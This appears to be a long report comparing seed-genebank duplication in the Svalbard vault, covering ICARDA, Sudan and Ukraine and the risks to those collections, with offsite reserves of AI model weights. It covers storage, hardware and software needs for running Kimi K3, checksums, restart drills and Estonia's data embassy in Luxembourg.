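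Ukraine's experience is closer to ICARDA's. Its main collection was in Kharkiv, near the Russian border, which came under attack in 2022. According to Herbold and Engels, a joint effort moved the collection in 2023. Ukraine sent nothing to Svalbard between the start of the full-scale invasion and October 2026, when its 773 samples arrived. During the most dangerous years, it protected the seeds mainly by moving the collection somewhere its own staff could reach, rather than by adding copies in the Arctic. This can work when an attack leaves time to pack, but it puts the original seeds at risk during the move.

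A team in Gaza has begun storing and documenting local seeds again after the war destroyed a seed bank there, according to ARY News' *Gaza seed bank rebuilds after wartime destruction* (2026). As in Syria, rebuilding depends on local people who know the varieties and on growers or institutions that still have some of them.

These cases are too few and too varied to show how much a backup helps on average. A genebank that duplicates its seeds is also likely to have better funding, staff and records, any of which might help it survive. But the losses in Thailand and Iraq fit the simple explanation that a damaged genebank can recover only the seeds that someone else already has.

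Genebanks in danger can now seek help from the Crop Trust's Emergency Reserve for Genebanks. FAO's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault partners donate EUR 50 000* calls it the Emergency Reserve for Genebank Collections at Risk. In October 2026 the vault's three partners gave the reserve the EUR 50,000 they had received with the Princess of Asturias Award, a Spanish prize. The gift will help genebanks secure important seeds in Svalbard, according to Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Partners Direct Princess of Asturias Prize Money* (2026).

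The Crop Trust paid 65 cents a sample to prepare and ship ICARDA's seeds. At that rate, EUR 50,000 would cover more than 75,000 samples. The same amount would pay for less than a tenth of a year's regeneration at the pace ICARDA needed.

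## What could make the vault or the rebuilt collections fail?

The vault's best-known fault was that water got into its entrance tunnel, which Norway has since repaired. Seed ageing is harder to deal with, because the genebanks that must replace old seeds depend on uncertain funding. ICARDA has also faced a second war, near its new genebank in Lebanon.

### Water and warming

Asdal explains that meltwater and rain leaked into the entrance tunnel during the vault's first summers and that pumps removed the water. In October 2016, warm weather and heavy rain sent in more water than ever before. It ran about 15 metres into the tunnel and froze well short of the chambers where the seeds are stored.

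The incident and forecasts of further warming in Svalbard helped persuade Norway to build a new watertight tunnel, which workers finished in 2019. They also removed heat sources from the tunnel, dug drainage ditches outside, and put new cooling machines in a new building.

Herbold and Engels write that ice melted and water entered the entrance in 2022. Asdal's later article mentions no leak after the repairs, so Herbold and Engels may have misdated the 2016 incident. If their date is right, the new tunnel leaked within three years.

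Svalbard is warming several times faster than the world average. The rock around the chambers is still between −3 and −5 °C, and the 40 to 60 metres of rock above them slow the heat from the surface. Asdal expects a warmer climate to increase the vault's electricity use without endangering the seeds. That is reasonable while the cooling system works, since genebanks in hot countries also keep seeds at −18 °C. The vault gets its power from a public power station and has generators for outages. But if the cooling fails, the permafrost is the backup, and it becomes less useful as it warms.

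The seeds would also be hard to use if their records disappeared. NordGen therefore prints each box's inventory on a strip of nanofilm, a long-lasting storage medium, and attaches it to the box. By the end of 2025 it had labelled every box deposited up to 2023. That year it also fixed bugs in the online catalogue and spent more than twice its budget for outside contractors, partly because a new data company had to learn the system.

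### How stored seeds age

Even in a dry, frozen seed, slow chemical reactions damage membranes, proteins and DNA until the seed can no longer sprout. The lifespans of seeds in a packet are spread around an average, so the share able to sprout can stay high for decades and then fall quickly.

Suppose the seeds in a packet live for 100 years on average, with a standard deviation of 25 years. If their lifespans follow a bell curve, about 98 per cent will still be alive after 50 years, 84 per cent after 75 years and half after 100. Genebank staff who tested the packet at 50 years might think it had hardly aged. At 100 years they could still grow new plants from the surviving half, but those plants would come from fewer parents and might have lost some of the accession's variation.

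Real lifespans differ widely between species, and between harvests of the same variety. Two experiments in Svalbard should help to measure them.

The older experiment is in the coal mine where the Nordic Gene Bank began storing its backup in 1984. About 13,000 samples stayed there in a steel container, at −3 to −4 °C without refrigeration, until the vault opened in 2008. The backup then moved to the vault, but the container still holds experimental seeds. Asdal lectured on the results twice in 2025, but Asdal's article on the vault gives no germination figures. Because the mine is about 14 degrees warmer than the vault, its seeds should age faster. They are a good guide to what would happen to the seeds in the vault if the cooling stopped for many years and the permafrost stayed cold.

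The newer experiment began in the vault itself in 2020 and will last 100 years. Six genebanks supplied seeds of 14 crops, with five genotypes (genetically distinct lines) of each, grown over three years. NordGen dried and packed them in its own laboratory so that all the samples were treated the same way. It placed the last samples in 2025, later than planned because of the pandemic and difficulties shipping seeds from outside Europe.

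Every ten years, staff will take out a set of identical samples and count how many seeds sprout. Each test box contains instructions for the laboratory and a paper record of the seeds' original germination rate and moisture content. These are included because the people who do the last tests will never have met those who designed them. The first tests are due in 2030, when the vault's oldest deposits will have been there for 22 years.

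The experiment includes wheat, barley, chickpea and pea, which ICARDA also stores, but not lentil, faba bean, grasspea, clover or any wild relatives of crops. ICARDA will therefore have to rely on its own tests for many of the species that are hardest to regrow.

### Replacing the early deposits

Genebanks deposited about 601,000 samples in the vault's first three years. Roughly half a million of these remain after ICARDA's withdrawals, more than a third of the present total. At the 2025 deposit rate of about 47,000 samples a year, genebanks would need more than ten years to replace them, even if they deposited nothing new.

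Many of these samples can wait, because well-dried wheat or barley may last for many decades. The urgent cases are short-lived species and seeds that were already old or badly dried when they arrived. NordGen relies on depositors' tests to find them.

Some genebanks have started sending fresh samples as they regenerate their own stocks. NordGen removes an old box once its owner has replaced every accession in it. By the end of 2025, however, only ICARDA's boxes had ever left the vault, so apparently no depositor had yet replaced the contents of a whole box.

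The depositor is responsible for growing the new seeds. Growing half a million accessions would cost about 11.5 million dollars, excluding shipping, based on the earlier rough estimate of 23 dollars an accession for ICARDA. A well-funded genebank would do much of this work anyway to maintain its own collection. Many poorer genebanks sent their first seeds only because a donor paid, and would probably need help again.

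BOLD, a programme that supports national genebanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America, is one of the main sources of that help. According to Crop Trust's *Impact Brief 22 Lebanon*, Norway has funded it since 2021 and it will last ten years. It is therefore due to end at about the time the first results from the new experiment arrive.

NordGen wants international projects to pay for replacement seeds as well as first deposits. Donors may be hard to persuade, because a fresh packet of an old accession doesn't increase the number of varieties in the vault. NordGen notes that deposits recently peaked in 2018, 2020 and 2023, when it invited genebanks to send seeds for anniversaries and a summit.

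### Funding for the vault and the genebanks

The vault is cheap to run. NordGen's part of the work cost 3.8 million Swedish kronor (about EUR 350,000) in 2025. Norway's agriculture ministry supplied 51 per cent of the year's contributions, the Crop Trust 46 per cent and NordGen the rest. Spending exceeded contributions, which reduced NordGen's reserve for the vault from about 640,000 kronor to 272,000, enough to cover less than four weeks of its costs. Norway could easily cover a shortfall of that size.

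The agreement between these three partners began on 1 July 2017 and runs for ten years. They do not appear to have announced a renewal, though little more than six months remain. A renewal seems likely, because they have already replaced one agreement with another and were still working together in October 2026, when they jointly gave away their prize money. If they failed to agree, Norway would still own the vault and have its contracts with the depositors, but it would need someone to do NordGen's work and would have to replace the Crop Trust's contribution.

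A shortage of money is more likely to do harm at the genebanks than at the vault. CGIAR's *Annual Technical Report 2024* (2025) shows an approved budget for its genebank programme of 22.4 million dollars in 2022 and 27.2 million in 2024, including money carried over. Both are below the 31.6 million in the 2017 plan, though the programmes may not have covered exactly the same work.

In 2024, 82 per cent of CGIAR's about 721,000 accessions had a safety duplicate, against a target of 90 per cent. Roughly 130,000 had none. Some of these are samples of crops such as potato and cassava, which genebanks usually keep as living plants or tissue that the vault cannot store.

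ICARDA has less financial security than some of the other centres. The Crop Trust has promised permanent funding to three CGIAR genebanks, but a collection must first meet targets for availability, duplication, record-keeping and quality. ICARDA still fell short of these targets in 2024. CGIAR expected ICARDA's cultivated crops to meet them within two or three years and its wild species to take longer.

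This rule gives genebanks a good reason to improve, and it keeps the Crop Trust from committing permanently to a badly run collection. But it also makes a genebank recovering from a disaster wait for the most reliable funding. ICARDA was still rebuilding when its income from CGIAR fell in 2025. If it postponed germination tests to save money, it might not discover damage to its seeds for years.

### Norway and the Svalbard Treaty

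Norway guarantees the vault's long-term management, but the deposit agreement lets Norway end a deposit after a change of policy. The Norwegian government still strongly supports the vault. In October 2026, agriculture minister Nils Kristen Sandtrøen said the latest deposits showed the importance of international cooperation, according to Xinhua.

The Svalbard Treaty of 1920 recognises Norway's sovereignty over the islands but gives citizens and companies of all member states equal rights to do business there. Russia, a member, has a mining settlement, Barentsburg, on the same island as the vault. The treaty also forbids naval bases, fortifications and any use of Svalbard for warlike purposes.

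The Svalbard Treaty's military restrictions lower the risk of an arms build-up around the vault, but they cannot stop an attack. German warships shelled Longyearbyen and Barentsburg in September 1943, 18 years after the treaty came into force. Norway belongs to NATO, so a war between NATO and Russia could reach Svalbard.

Rival governments have some shared interest in leaving the vault alone. At the end of 2025 it held 156,950 samples from the United States' national collection, 6,082 from Russia's Vavilov Institute and 5,700 from North Korea. Ukraine, Israel and a Palestinian organisation also had seeds there. The vault's advisory panel considers its non-political character important for keeping depositors' trust. Still, a government at war might care little about a few thousand duplicates of seeds it also has at home.

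An attack is less likely to destroy the seeds than to stop people from retrieving them. Planes might not fly to Longyearbyen, or Norway might close the area. A genebank that had just lost its own collection would then have to wait or turn to its other duplicates. A reserve of AI models could reduce this problem by letting depositors retrieve files over a network, but thieves could also use the network to break in.

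### War near Terbol

When ICARDA moved its genebank to Terbol, in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, Scientific American quoted Michiel van Slageren, a former ICARDA scientist, who called it a "brilliant move" because the valley has such varied growing conditions, but worried that the Syrian war might spread into Lebanon. Mariana Yazbek, the genebank's manager, later told New Lines Magazine that it was "here to stay".

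A different war endangered ICARDA's facilities in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley when fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group, intensified in September 2024 and reached the valley. Food Tank's *Conflict Threatens to Generate Another Cycle of Refugee Seeds* (2024) reports that missiles landed within six kilometres of at least one of the five facilities there. Earth Island Journal's *Refugee Seeds* reports that they landed that close to several. The two accounts are not independent, because the same Lebanese American botanist wrote both and has cousins who once worked for ICARDA.

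The articles describe damage to electricity and water supplies throughout the valley, and strikes near villages and refugee camps where ICARDA's staff lived, but neither reports a direct hit on the genebank. Workers at international organisations in the area were advised to stay at home or go to the far north of the country. The botanist wanted a demilitarised zone 20 kilometres across around every seed bank, guarded by United Nations peacekeepers.

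ICARDA responded by moving seeds of 14 crop species from Lebanon to Morocco. In ICARDA's *Reflections and a Look Ahead to 2025* (2025), its director general, Aly Abousabaa, calls this emergency transfer a key achievement of 2024 but does not say how many accessions were moved. He also says that research continued without interruption, whereas Earth Island Journal describes dramatic disruption to field trials and regeneration. Both could be partly right, since ICARDA works in many countries and the article is about Lebanon.

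ICARDA was better prepared than it had been in Syria, where in 2012 it had to ask Turkey and Lebanon to take in seed packets that had no duplicate abroad. In 2024 it had its own genebank in Rabat, and according to Earth Island Journal all the seeds at risk had copies elsewhere. ICARDA had also rebuilt its deposits in Svalbard, which stood at 124,658 samples at the end of 2025, more than it had withdrawn. Le360's *Morocco sends seed collection to the world's largest crop vault in Norway* (2026) reports that it added another 1,172 in July 2026.

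Moving the regeneration work would be much harder. The isolation cages are at Terbol, and some of the wild relatives are unwelcome in Moroccan fields. If ICARDA had to leave Lebanon, the seeds would probably survive, but breeders might have to wait several more years for the species that were already slowest to return.

ICARDA's genebank at Terbol, Lebanon, remains exposed to conflict and earthquakes. Lebanon's separate national genebank quickly resumed work after the 2024 conflict, according to the Crop Trust, but La Brèche's *Au Liban, la résistance passe aussi par les semences paysannes* (2026) describes almost daily bombing around the southern city of Tyre in April 2026. ICARDA's Moroccan site had the lowest natural hazard score of the 80 genebanks that Herbold and Engels assessed, at 5 out of 300.

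Sudan's national genebank had far fewer seeds in the vault when war broke out in Sudan in 2023. Crop Trust's *Getting Genebanks Back Up on Their Feet* reports that the genebank holds more than 17,000 accessions. Staff packed some of them in 2024 and sent them through Port Sudan to Norway, with money from BOLD. NordGen had to dry and repack the seeds in Sweden before putting 1,884 samples in the vault in February 2025. By the end of that year, Sudan had 4,727 samples in Svalbard, little more than a quarter of its collection. The Crop Trust's emergency fund paid for solar panels at a smaller genebank in El Obeid so that it would not depend on the grid for power.

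### When one event can reach every copy

Copies protect one another only if the same event cannot destroy them all. If each site has a 1 per cent chance of disaster in any year and the dangers are unrelated, the chance of losing two sites in the same year is one in 10,000, and the chance of losing three is one in a million. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance each year of an event that would destroy every copy, the yearly risk of losing them all cannot fall below one in 1,000, however many copies there are.

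The time needed to replace a lost copy matters too. With two sites and the same 1 per cent annual risk, a genebank that takes ten years to replace a lost copy has almost a 10 per cent chance of losing the other one in the meantime. If it takes one year, the chance is 1 per cent. This is one reason to worry about ICARDA's forage plants, which take so long to regrow.

Asdal argues that the further away a duplicate is, the less likely one accident, disaster or political crisis is to strike both sites. That is true of most physical dangers. A battle around Aleppo, for example, could not have damaged the seeds in Mexico or Svalbard. But distance does not protect against problems that spread through shared funding, staff or methods.

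ICARDA's genebanks in Lebanon and Morocco are at opposite ends of the Mediterranean, but they share management and most of their donors. CIMMYT, which holds many of ICARDA's duplicates, also depends on CGIAR funding. A deep cut to that funding could therefore weaken the original collection and its duplicates at the same time. The damage would be slow, because frozen seeds can survive for years while a genebank looks for new donors.

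If staff mislabel a harvest or fail to dry it properly before dividing it between genebanks, every packet will have the same fault. An older duplicate from a different harvest would be a useful safeguard, which is a reason to keep some old packets after fresh ones arrive.

Keeping copies of an AI model in three data centres on three continents would protect it from a fire or an invasion. But if one cloud company owned all three, a single administrator with enough access might be able to delete every copy, and a government with authority over the company might be able to order their deletion. Independent copies would need different owners, staff and computer systems, in countries that the same government could not easily pressure.

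As long as one good copy of an AI model survives, its custodian can replace the others in hours or days, whereas ICARDA needs years to rebuild its seed collections. But someone has to notice the loss first, so the custodians would have to check their copies often and tell one another when a copy failed.

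## What would have to be stored so that an AI model could be put back to work?

A custodian could keep a perfect copy of a model's weights for decades and still be unable to run the model. What else a reserve must store depends on whether its users want to run the model unchanged, adapt it to new work, or train a successor.

Kimi K3 is a good example because so much about it is public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model's weights in July 2026, and several cloud companies have described how to run it. The official description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The table lists what a reserve would need for a model of that size, with rough estimates for power and accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models).

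| | Run the saved model | Adapt it | Train a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final version | Also earlier versions, at higher precision | Useful as a starting point |
| Architecture description | Complete | Complete | Complete, with notes on designs that failed |
| Tokenizer and prompt format | Exact versions | Exact versions | Can be new |
| Serving code | With all the software it depends on | The same | Revised for the new model |
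| Training data and methods | None | Examples and code for the new work | All the text, code, settings and logs |
| Test results | Scores and sample answers | Scores before and after each change | Scores throughout training |
| Accelerators | 8 | From about 8 to 160 | Thousands |
| Power | Over 10 kilowatts | Up to a few hundred kilowatts | Megawatts |
| Staff | A few engineers | Engineers who have trained models | A research team |

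### Running the saved model

The architecture description specifies which calculations to do with the weights and in what order. K3 has 93 layers, and each layer but one contains 896 blocks called experts. For each piece of text, the model selects and uses only 16 experts in each of those layers. A mistake in details like these could turn the output into nonsense.

The model also needs its tokenizer, a program that splits text into short pieces called tokens and gives each one a number. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens. Another model's tokenizer would number the pieces differently, so K3 would receive gibberish. K3's input also needs special markers between its instructions, the user's words and the results of any tools it has used. Many models come with a simple template for adding these markers, but K3 uses a Python program, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). A reserve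 would have to keep that program too.

Serving code is the software that loads the weights, spreads them over many chips and handles requests. vLLM is a widely used open-source example. When K3 came out, vLLM supported it only through Docker images, which package a program with most of the other software it uses. Some of that software was still in pre-release versions. Anyone who had saved only the installation instructions might find years later that those versions were no longer online. A reserve should therefore hold the complete image, and also the source code for engineers who need to change it.

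The vLLM team began this work before the release, and an independent programmer later sped up part of the code. A company that keeps its weights secret gets no such help. A reserve of its models would have to include the company's own serving code, which might need rewriting to work outside the company's data centres.

### Storage and chips for Kimi K3

The storage a model needs is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each one. Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 2 bytes each, a common choice, it would take up 5.6 terabytes. But Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with most of its parameters rounded to 4 bits, or half a byte. If every parameter took half a byte, the total would be 1.4 terabytes.

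The cloud company Hyperstack measured the actual files at 1,560.94 gigabytes. They average about 4.5 bits per parameter rather than 4 because, according to Runpod, another cloud company, only the experts use 4 bits, other parts of the model use 16, and the files also contain scaling factors for the rounded numbers. They would fit on one 2-terabyte portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could send them in about three and a half hours.

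Running the model is much harder than storing it. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but the next token may use different experts, so accelerators normally hold the whole model in memory. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to vLLM (2026). Holding K3's 1,560.94 gigabytes of weights therefore takes at least six B300s.

The accelerators also need working memory for intermediate results and for a record of each conversation so far. An extra 20 per cent for this brings the total to about 1,873 gigabytes, which would take seven B300s. In practice the minimum is eight, because Nvidia sells them in servers of eight and the standard set-up splits the model evenly among them.

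The same calculation for Nvidia's older accelerators gives larger numbers.

| Accelerator | Memory each | Fewest that can hold the weights | Number in a working set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |

Spheron, also a cloud company, calculates that K3 would leave about 743 gigabytes of memory free on eight B300s, while eight B200s are about 25 gigabytes short. The vLLM project nevertheless writes that K3 "can barely fit" in one server of eight B300s, which is also fair, because long conversations with many users would soon fill the free memory. Runpod's tested set-up for one such server limits each conversation to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of what K3 can handle.

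A small office could manage with one server, but a government would need many. vLLM recommends several servers for real traffic, and its published benchmark settings for 16 GB200 chips go up to 56 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA describes setups with 32 H200s or 16 GB300s. Renting 32 H100s from Hyperstack costs $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

In an emergency, a model might run without accelerators. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, Discoverer's guide to running an earlier Kimi model, describes a server with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough to hold K3. If someone had written the necessary software, the server's main processors could in principle run the model at perhaps a few words a second. That would be fast enough to check that the saved files worked, but too slow for public services.

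vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for running the model, covers accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, so most host countries would depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

### Adapting the model

A restored government might want to teach a saved model about new laws and recent events, or train it out of behaviour that officials did not trust.

Moonshot AI adapted K3 in this way itself. In October 2026 it announced K3.1 Pro, which *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers teach an already trained model to carry out tasks well. On one of the company's own tests of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models.

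K3.1 Pro also uses sparse attention, which handles long texts with less computation, and vLLM lists this among the features it had to support. Serving code that works for one version of a model may therefore fail with the next, so a reserve should store each version with its matching code.

The hardware needed depends on how much of the model people want to change. A common way of adjusting every parameter uses about 16 bytes of memory for each one, because it stores the parameter, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. For K3 that would be 44.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 156 B300s, or 20 servers. Another method leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of extra ones. It needs little more memory than running the model, but it is less suited to large changes.

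A reserve could make adaptation easier by storing more than the public files. Runpod notes that there is no public 16-bit version of K3, so outsiders have to start from rounded numbers. Moonshot AI presumably kept more precise ones during training. It could deposit those and a copy of the model from before post-training, which would be a better starting point for anyone who wanted to undo the company's choices about how the model behaves. Each copy would take about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

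### Training a successor

Training a new model of similar ability would require the original developer's training text, the code that prepared it and the settings for each stage. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its V4 Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that comes to 128 terabytes, about 80 times the size of K3's weights. A few hard drives could hold the text, but copyright and privacy law might prevent a host from accepting it.

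The computing is a much bigger obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so its main training run took at least 6 × 49 billion parameters × 32 trillion tokens, or about 9.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. At a million billion useful calculations a second each, eight accelerators would take about 37 years, even if the model fitted in their memory, while 10,000 would take about 11 days. These figures leave out post-training and failed experiments.

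Most developers that publish weights do not publish enough for someone else to repeat the training. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model "open weights" if anyone can download and run it, and "open source" if the training data and code are available too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outside that sample, a Swiss public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code, and Lambert lists several other fully open projects, including Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia.

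Even complete code and data leave out some of what happened during training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes the release of a 120-billion-parameter model. The model's developers published the weights and training code, and also kept logs, intermediate copies and records of training sessions, which document how they made the model in more detail than the code can. Engineers often change settings during a long run, for example after a fault. A team training a successor would benefit from knowing what they changed and why.

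Repeating the training would not recreate the original model exactly. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports on models small enough to train in 10 or 11 hours each on a single accelerator, yet retraining one on a different device gives slightly different numbers. Retraining is therefore more like breeding a new variety from the same parents than recovering a stored accession. People who need a particular model, perhaps because they have already tested it and trust it, need its weights.

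### What ages in a store of weights

Unlike ICARDA's seeds, weights don't have to be regenerated. One good copy of K3 is enough to make any number of others, each in a few hours and for the price of the drives.

However, weights depend on technology in a way that seeds do not. A wheat seed needs soil, water and sunlight, which will still be available in a hundred years, and a farmer can sow it without knowing how anyone stored it. K3 needs chips that only a few companies design and few places have enough of, and software written for those chips.

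Storage media are the easiest part to replace. Hard drives often fail within ten years, so custodians have to move the files to new drives regularly. File formats can go out of use, but a programmer can write a new reader if the reserve includes a plain description of the format.

Software can become outdated much sooner. According to Discoverer's guide, Kimi K2.5 needs at least version 12.1 of CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's chips, and version 535 of Nvidia's driver. The K3 image needs CUDA 13 and driver 580. An operator who kept an old server unchanged could still run K2.5, but would have to update the server to run K3. New chips may not work with old drivers, so when the last old server breaks, someone has to adapt the saved software to different hardware.

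A reserve could prepare for this by storing a short, simple program that does the model's calculations correctly but slowly, without relying on any particular chip. Engineers could use it as a guide when writing faster code for new machines, then check the new code by comparing the two programs' answers.

Software may fail to start if a single component is missing, whereas a packet of seeds can still produce plants when half of them are dead. A model also loses much of its value in storage, even if every file is intact. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best proprietary models when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

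### Checksums

For computer files, the counterpart of a germination test is a checksum. A program reads the whole file and calculates a short string of characters from it. With a good method, changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different string. The depositor records the checksum when it hands over the file, and the custodian can recalculate it at any time to see whether the file has changed.

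A checksum covers the entire file without using any of it up, whereas a germination test uses up seeds and covers only a sample. At 200 megabytes a second, the speed of an ordinary hard drive, a computer could check all of K3 in a little over two hours. The model comes in 96 files averaging about 16 gigabytes, so if one were damaged, the custodian could replace only that file with a copy from another site.

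A checksum is in one respect a weaker test than sprouting a seed, which shows that the seed can grow. A matching checksum shows only that a file has not changed. The file could have been incomplete from the start, or no working software might be left to run it, so the only way to find out whether the model works is to start it.

### How often do published models still run?

K3 shows how quickly a restart can go under good conditions. Hyperstack's engineers ran it on 32 H100s, although vLLM's launch guide describes eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355Xs as the easiest setup. The model was ready eleven minutes after they started the software, and it then answered questions and used tools. They did this on 28 July 2026, the day after the release, with current software and skilled staff, so it is weak evidence of how a restart would go in ten years.

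Less prominent models often fail sooner. Li, Petrovic and Park (2026), in *Bolo*, tested 5,444 models from Hugging Face, all with above-average downloads and none larger than 16 gigabytes. They tried to run each model by copying its official instructions. Averaged across task types, 69.3 per cent worked. Adding missing software packages raised the figure to 88 per cent, and AI agents that read the error messages and repaired the code raised it to about 97 per cent.

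Some of the repaired programs ran without an error but did not use the model properly, for instance because they ignored the input and printed a few meaningless lines. Li and colleagues removed the programs that an automatic check flagged as suspicious, including some valid ones, and put the final figure at 95.6 per cent.

These results are partly encouraging, because most of the failures had simple causes. The agents also wrote programs that ran for 86 per cent of another 1,581 models, which the standard software library did not cover, at about 9 cents a model. But the agents depended on a commercial AI service, and a group cut off by a hostile government might have neither that service nor the online stores of software packages. A reserve could include a small AI model that runs on ordinary computers to help with such repairs.

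*From Release to Adoption* (2025), a study of difficulties that developers reported when reusing published models, found similar problems. It counted 42 cases of incompatible software, including conflicts with particular versions of Python or of an operating system, and another 27 of missing or unsupported components. Sometimes the weights themselves are hard to find. *DUEL* (2026) needed several small models that were not in any public library and had to be obtained from the people who had trained them.

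Records are often poor as well. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites two analyses. One, of 1.82 million models on Hugging Face, found that 96 per cent had at least one important piece of information missing or wrong. The other found that only 14 per cent of 159,000 models disclosed their training data. Many of these models are hobbyists' experiments that nobody expects to preserve, so a deliberate reserve ought to have much better records.

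Reproducing research from scratch is harder than running a finished model. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They rejected eight because the data or hardware was practically impossible to get, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the others. They fully or partly reproduced 86 per cent of the studies that shared both code and data, but only 33 per cent of those that shared data alone.

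Those percentages are imprecise because they come from only 22 studies, and the studies that shared code may also have been done more carefully. Gundersen and colleagues also found that good documentation of the data made a clear difference to success, but the quality of the code's documentation did not. This suggests that a developer should deposit its code in a reserve even if the code is untidy, and spend any spare time describing the data.

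All this evidence comes from fairly small or recent models. Nobody can yet test how well a large language model restarts after 20 years in storage, because none is that old.

### Restart drills

In a restart drill, a team tries to get the model working from the stored files. Members of the original team would be the wrong people to run it, because they would fill gaps in the instructions from memory, perhaps without noticing. After a takeover they might be unavailable because they were in prison, in hiding or working for the new ruler.

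A 2019 study by Raff, cited by Gundersen and colleagues, gives some evidence of how much developers leave out of their documents. Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers by writing new code, and the success rate rose from 63.5 to 84 per cent after Raff contacted the papers' authors. People using a reserve may have no one to contact, so the gaps need to be found while the developers can still answer questions.

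The drill team should therefore start with only what the reserve contains, on computers with no internet connection. Otherwise the software might download a missing component without anyone noticing that the reserve lacked it. The team would check the files against their checksums, start the model and run the stored tests. They would also record how long each step took and any questions they could not answer, so that the developer could add the missing information to the reserve.

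The tests matter because a model can start normally and still be faulty. According to vLLM's instructions for K3, a mismatch between two settings on some AMD chips can corrupt the output without producing an error, and the standard health check does not test the connections between servers. Operators should send the model a real question, such as the sum of 17 and 25, and check the logs for transfer errors. A simple sum might not reveal a subtle fault, so a reserve should also include harder tests with known results.

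K3's official description could supply some of these. It reports a score of 93.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and gives the settings Moonshot AI used. A drill team would not get exactly the same score, because a model's output is partly random. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how close a repeated result must be, for instance within two standard deviations of the original average. If the developer's scores had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, any score from 91.5 to 95.5 per cent would pass. The same paper advises researchers to record the exact model version, prompts, sampling settings and software, and a drill team would need all of these.

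How often to hold drills depends on how quickly faults develop. Suppose a reserve has a 10 per cent chance each year of developing a fault that would prevent a restart, and that every drill finds and fixes any such fault. The reserve would be unusable about 5 per cent of the time with a drill every year, and about 22 per cent of the time with one every five years. The real risk is unknown, but the first few drills would give some idea of it. An extra drill would make sense whenever the host replaced its chips or the developer deposited a new version.

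A drill would cost little compared with training a model. At Hyperstack's price, renting 32 H100s for a week would cost about 10,750 dollars, plus the team's wages. But a rented cloud service might not accept the reserve's users in a crisis, so at least some drills should use the computers those users would have.

If the weights are secret, every drill that uses them gives someone another chance to steal them. LMCache, which makes software for use with vLLM, describes a way to test K3's serving code with random numbers in place of the real weights. A team could use this method to frequently test chips, drivers and network connections. A model with random weights produces nonsense, so the team would still occasionally need the real weights to check the answers, preferably on the host's own secure computers.

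## What offsite reserves of data and AI models already exist?

Several governments and non-profit organisations already keep digital copies out of reach of whatever might destroy the originals. Estonia keeps copies of state databases in Luxembourg, where they have much the same legal protection as an embassy's files. Ukraine moved many of its registers abroad after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Two archives preserve publicly available software, one on film in Svalbard and the other on servers in several European countries. The AI developer Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its retired models, but in its announcement it didn't name anyone outside the company who will hold a copy.

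### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia provides most government services online, so an attack that wiped its databases could stop it from collecting taxes or paying pensions. In June 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of databases there, an arrangement both governments describe as a kind of embassy for data. GovInsider reports that Estonia chose ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system and the registers of businesses, pensions and identity documents.

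The site can also run Estonia's most critical services, according to e-Estonia, the country's showcase for its digital government. Estonia could therefore use the data in Luxembourg, whereas a seed depositor has to take its boxes out of Svalbard before it can use the seeds.

Estonia leases a dedicated space in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government, and owns the servers in it. Estonia's Information System Authority is responsible for the servers' security, according to OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government.

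The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, was not written with server rooms in mind. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains that Estonia didn't want to be the first country to test in court whether the convention covered them. Estonia and Luxembourg instead wrote their own rules in the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017).

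Article 3 bars Luxembourg officials, judges, soldiers and police officers from entering the space without approval from Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg may presume approval only in a fire or similar emergency. Article 5 makes Estonia's equipment immune from every form of legal process, and Article 6 treats the data as Estonia's state archives, which nobody in Luxembourg may search or seize. If a company won a lawsuit against Estonia and asked a Luxembourg court to seize the servers as payment, the court would have to refuse. Police who wanted a file from the servers would have to ask Estonia.

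Luxembourg must also guard the site to the same standard as its own sites. Estonia may encrypt its communications with the site, and if an emergency cuts the connection, the site gets the same priority as an embassy.

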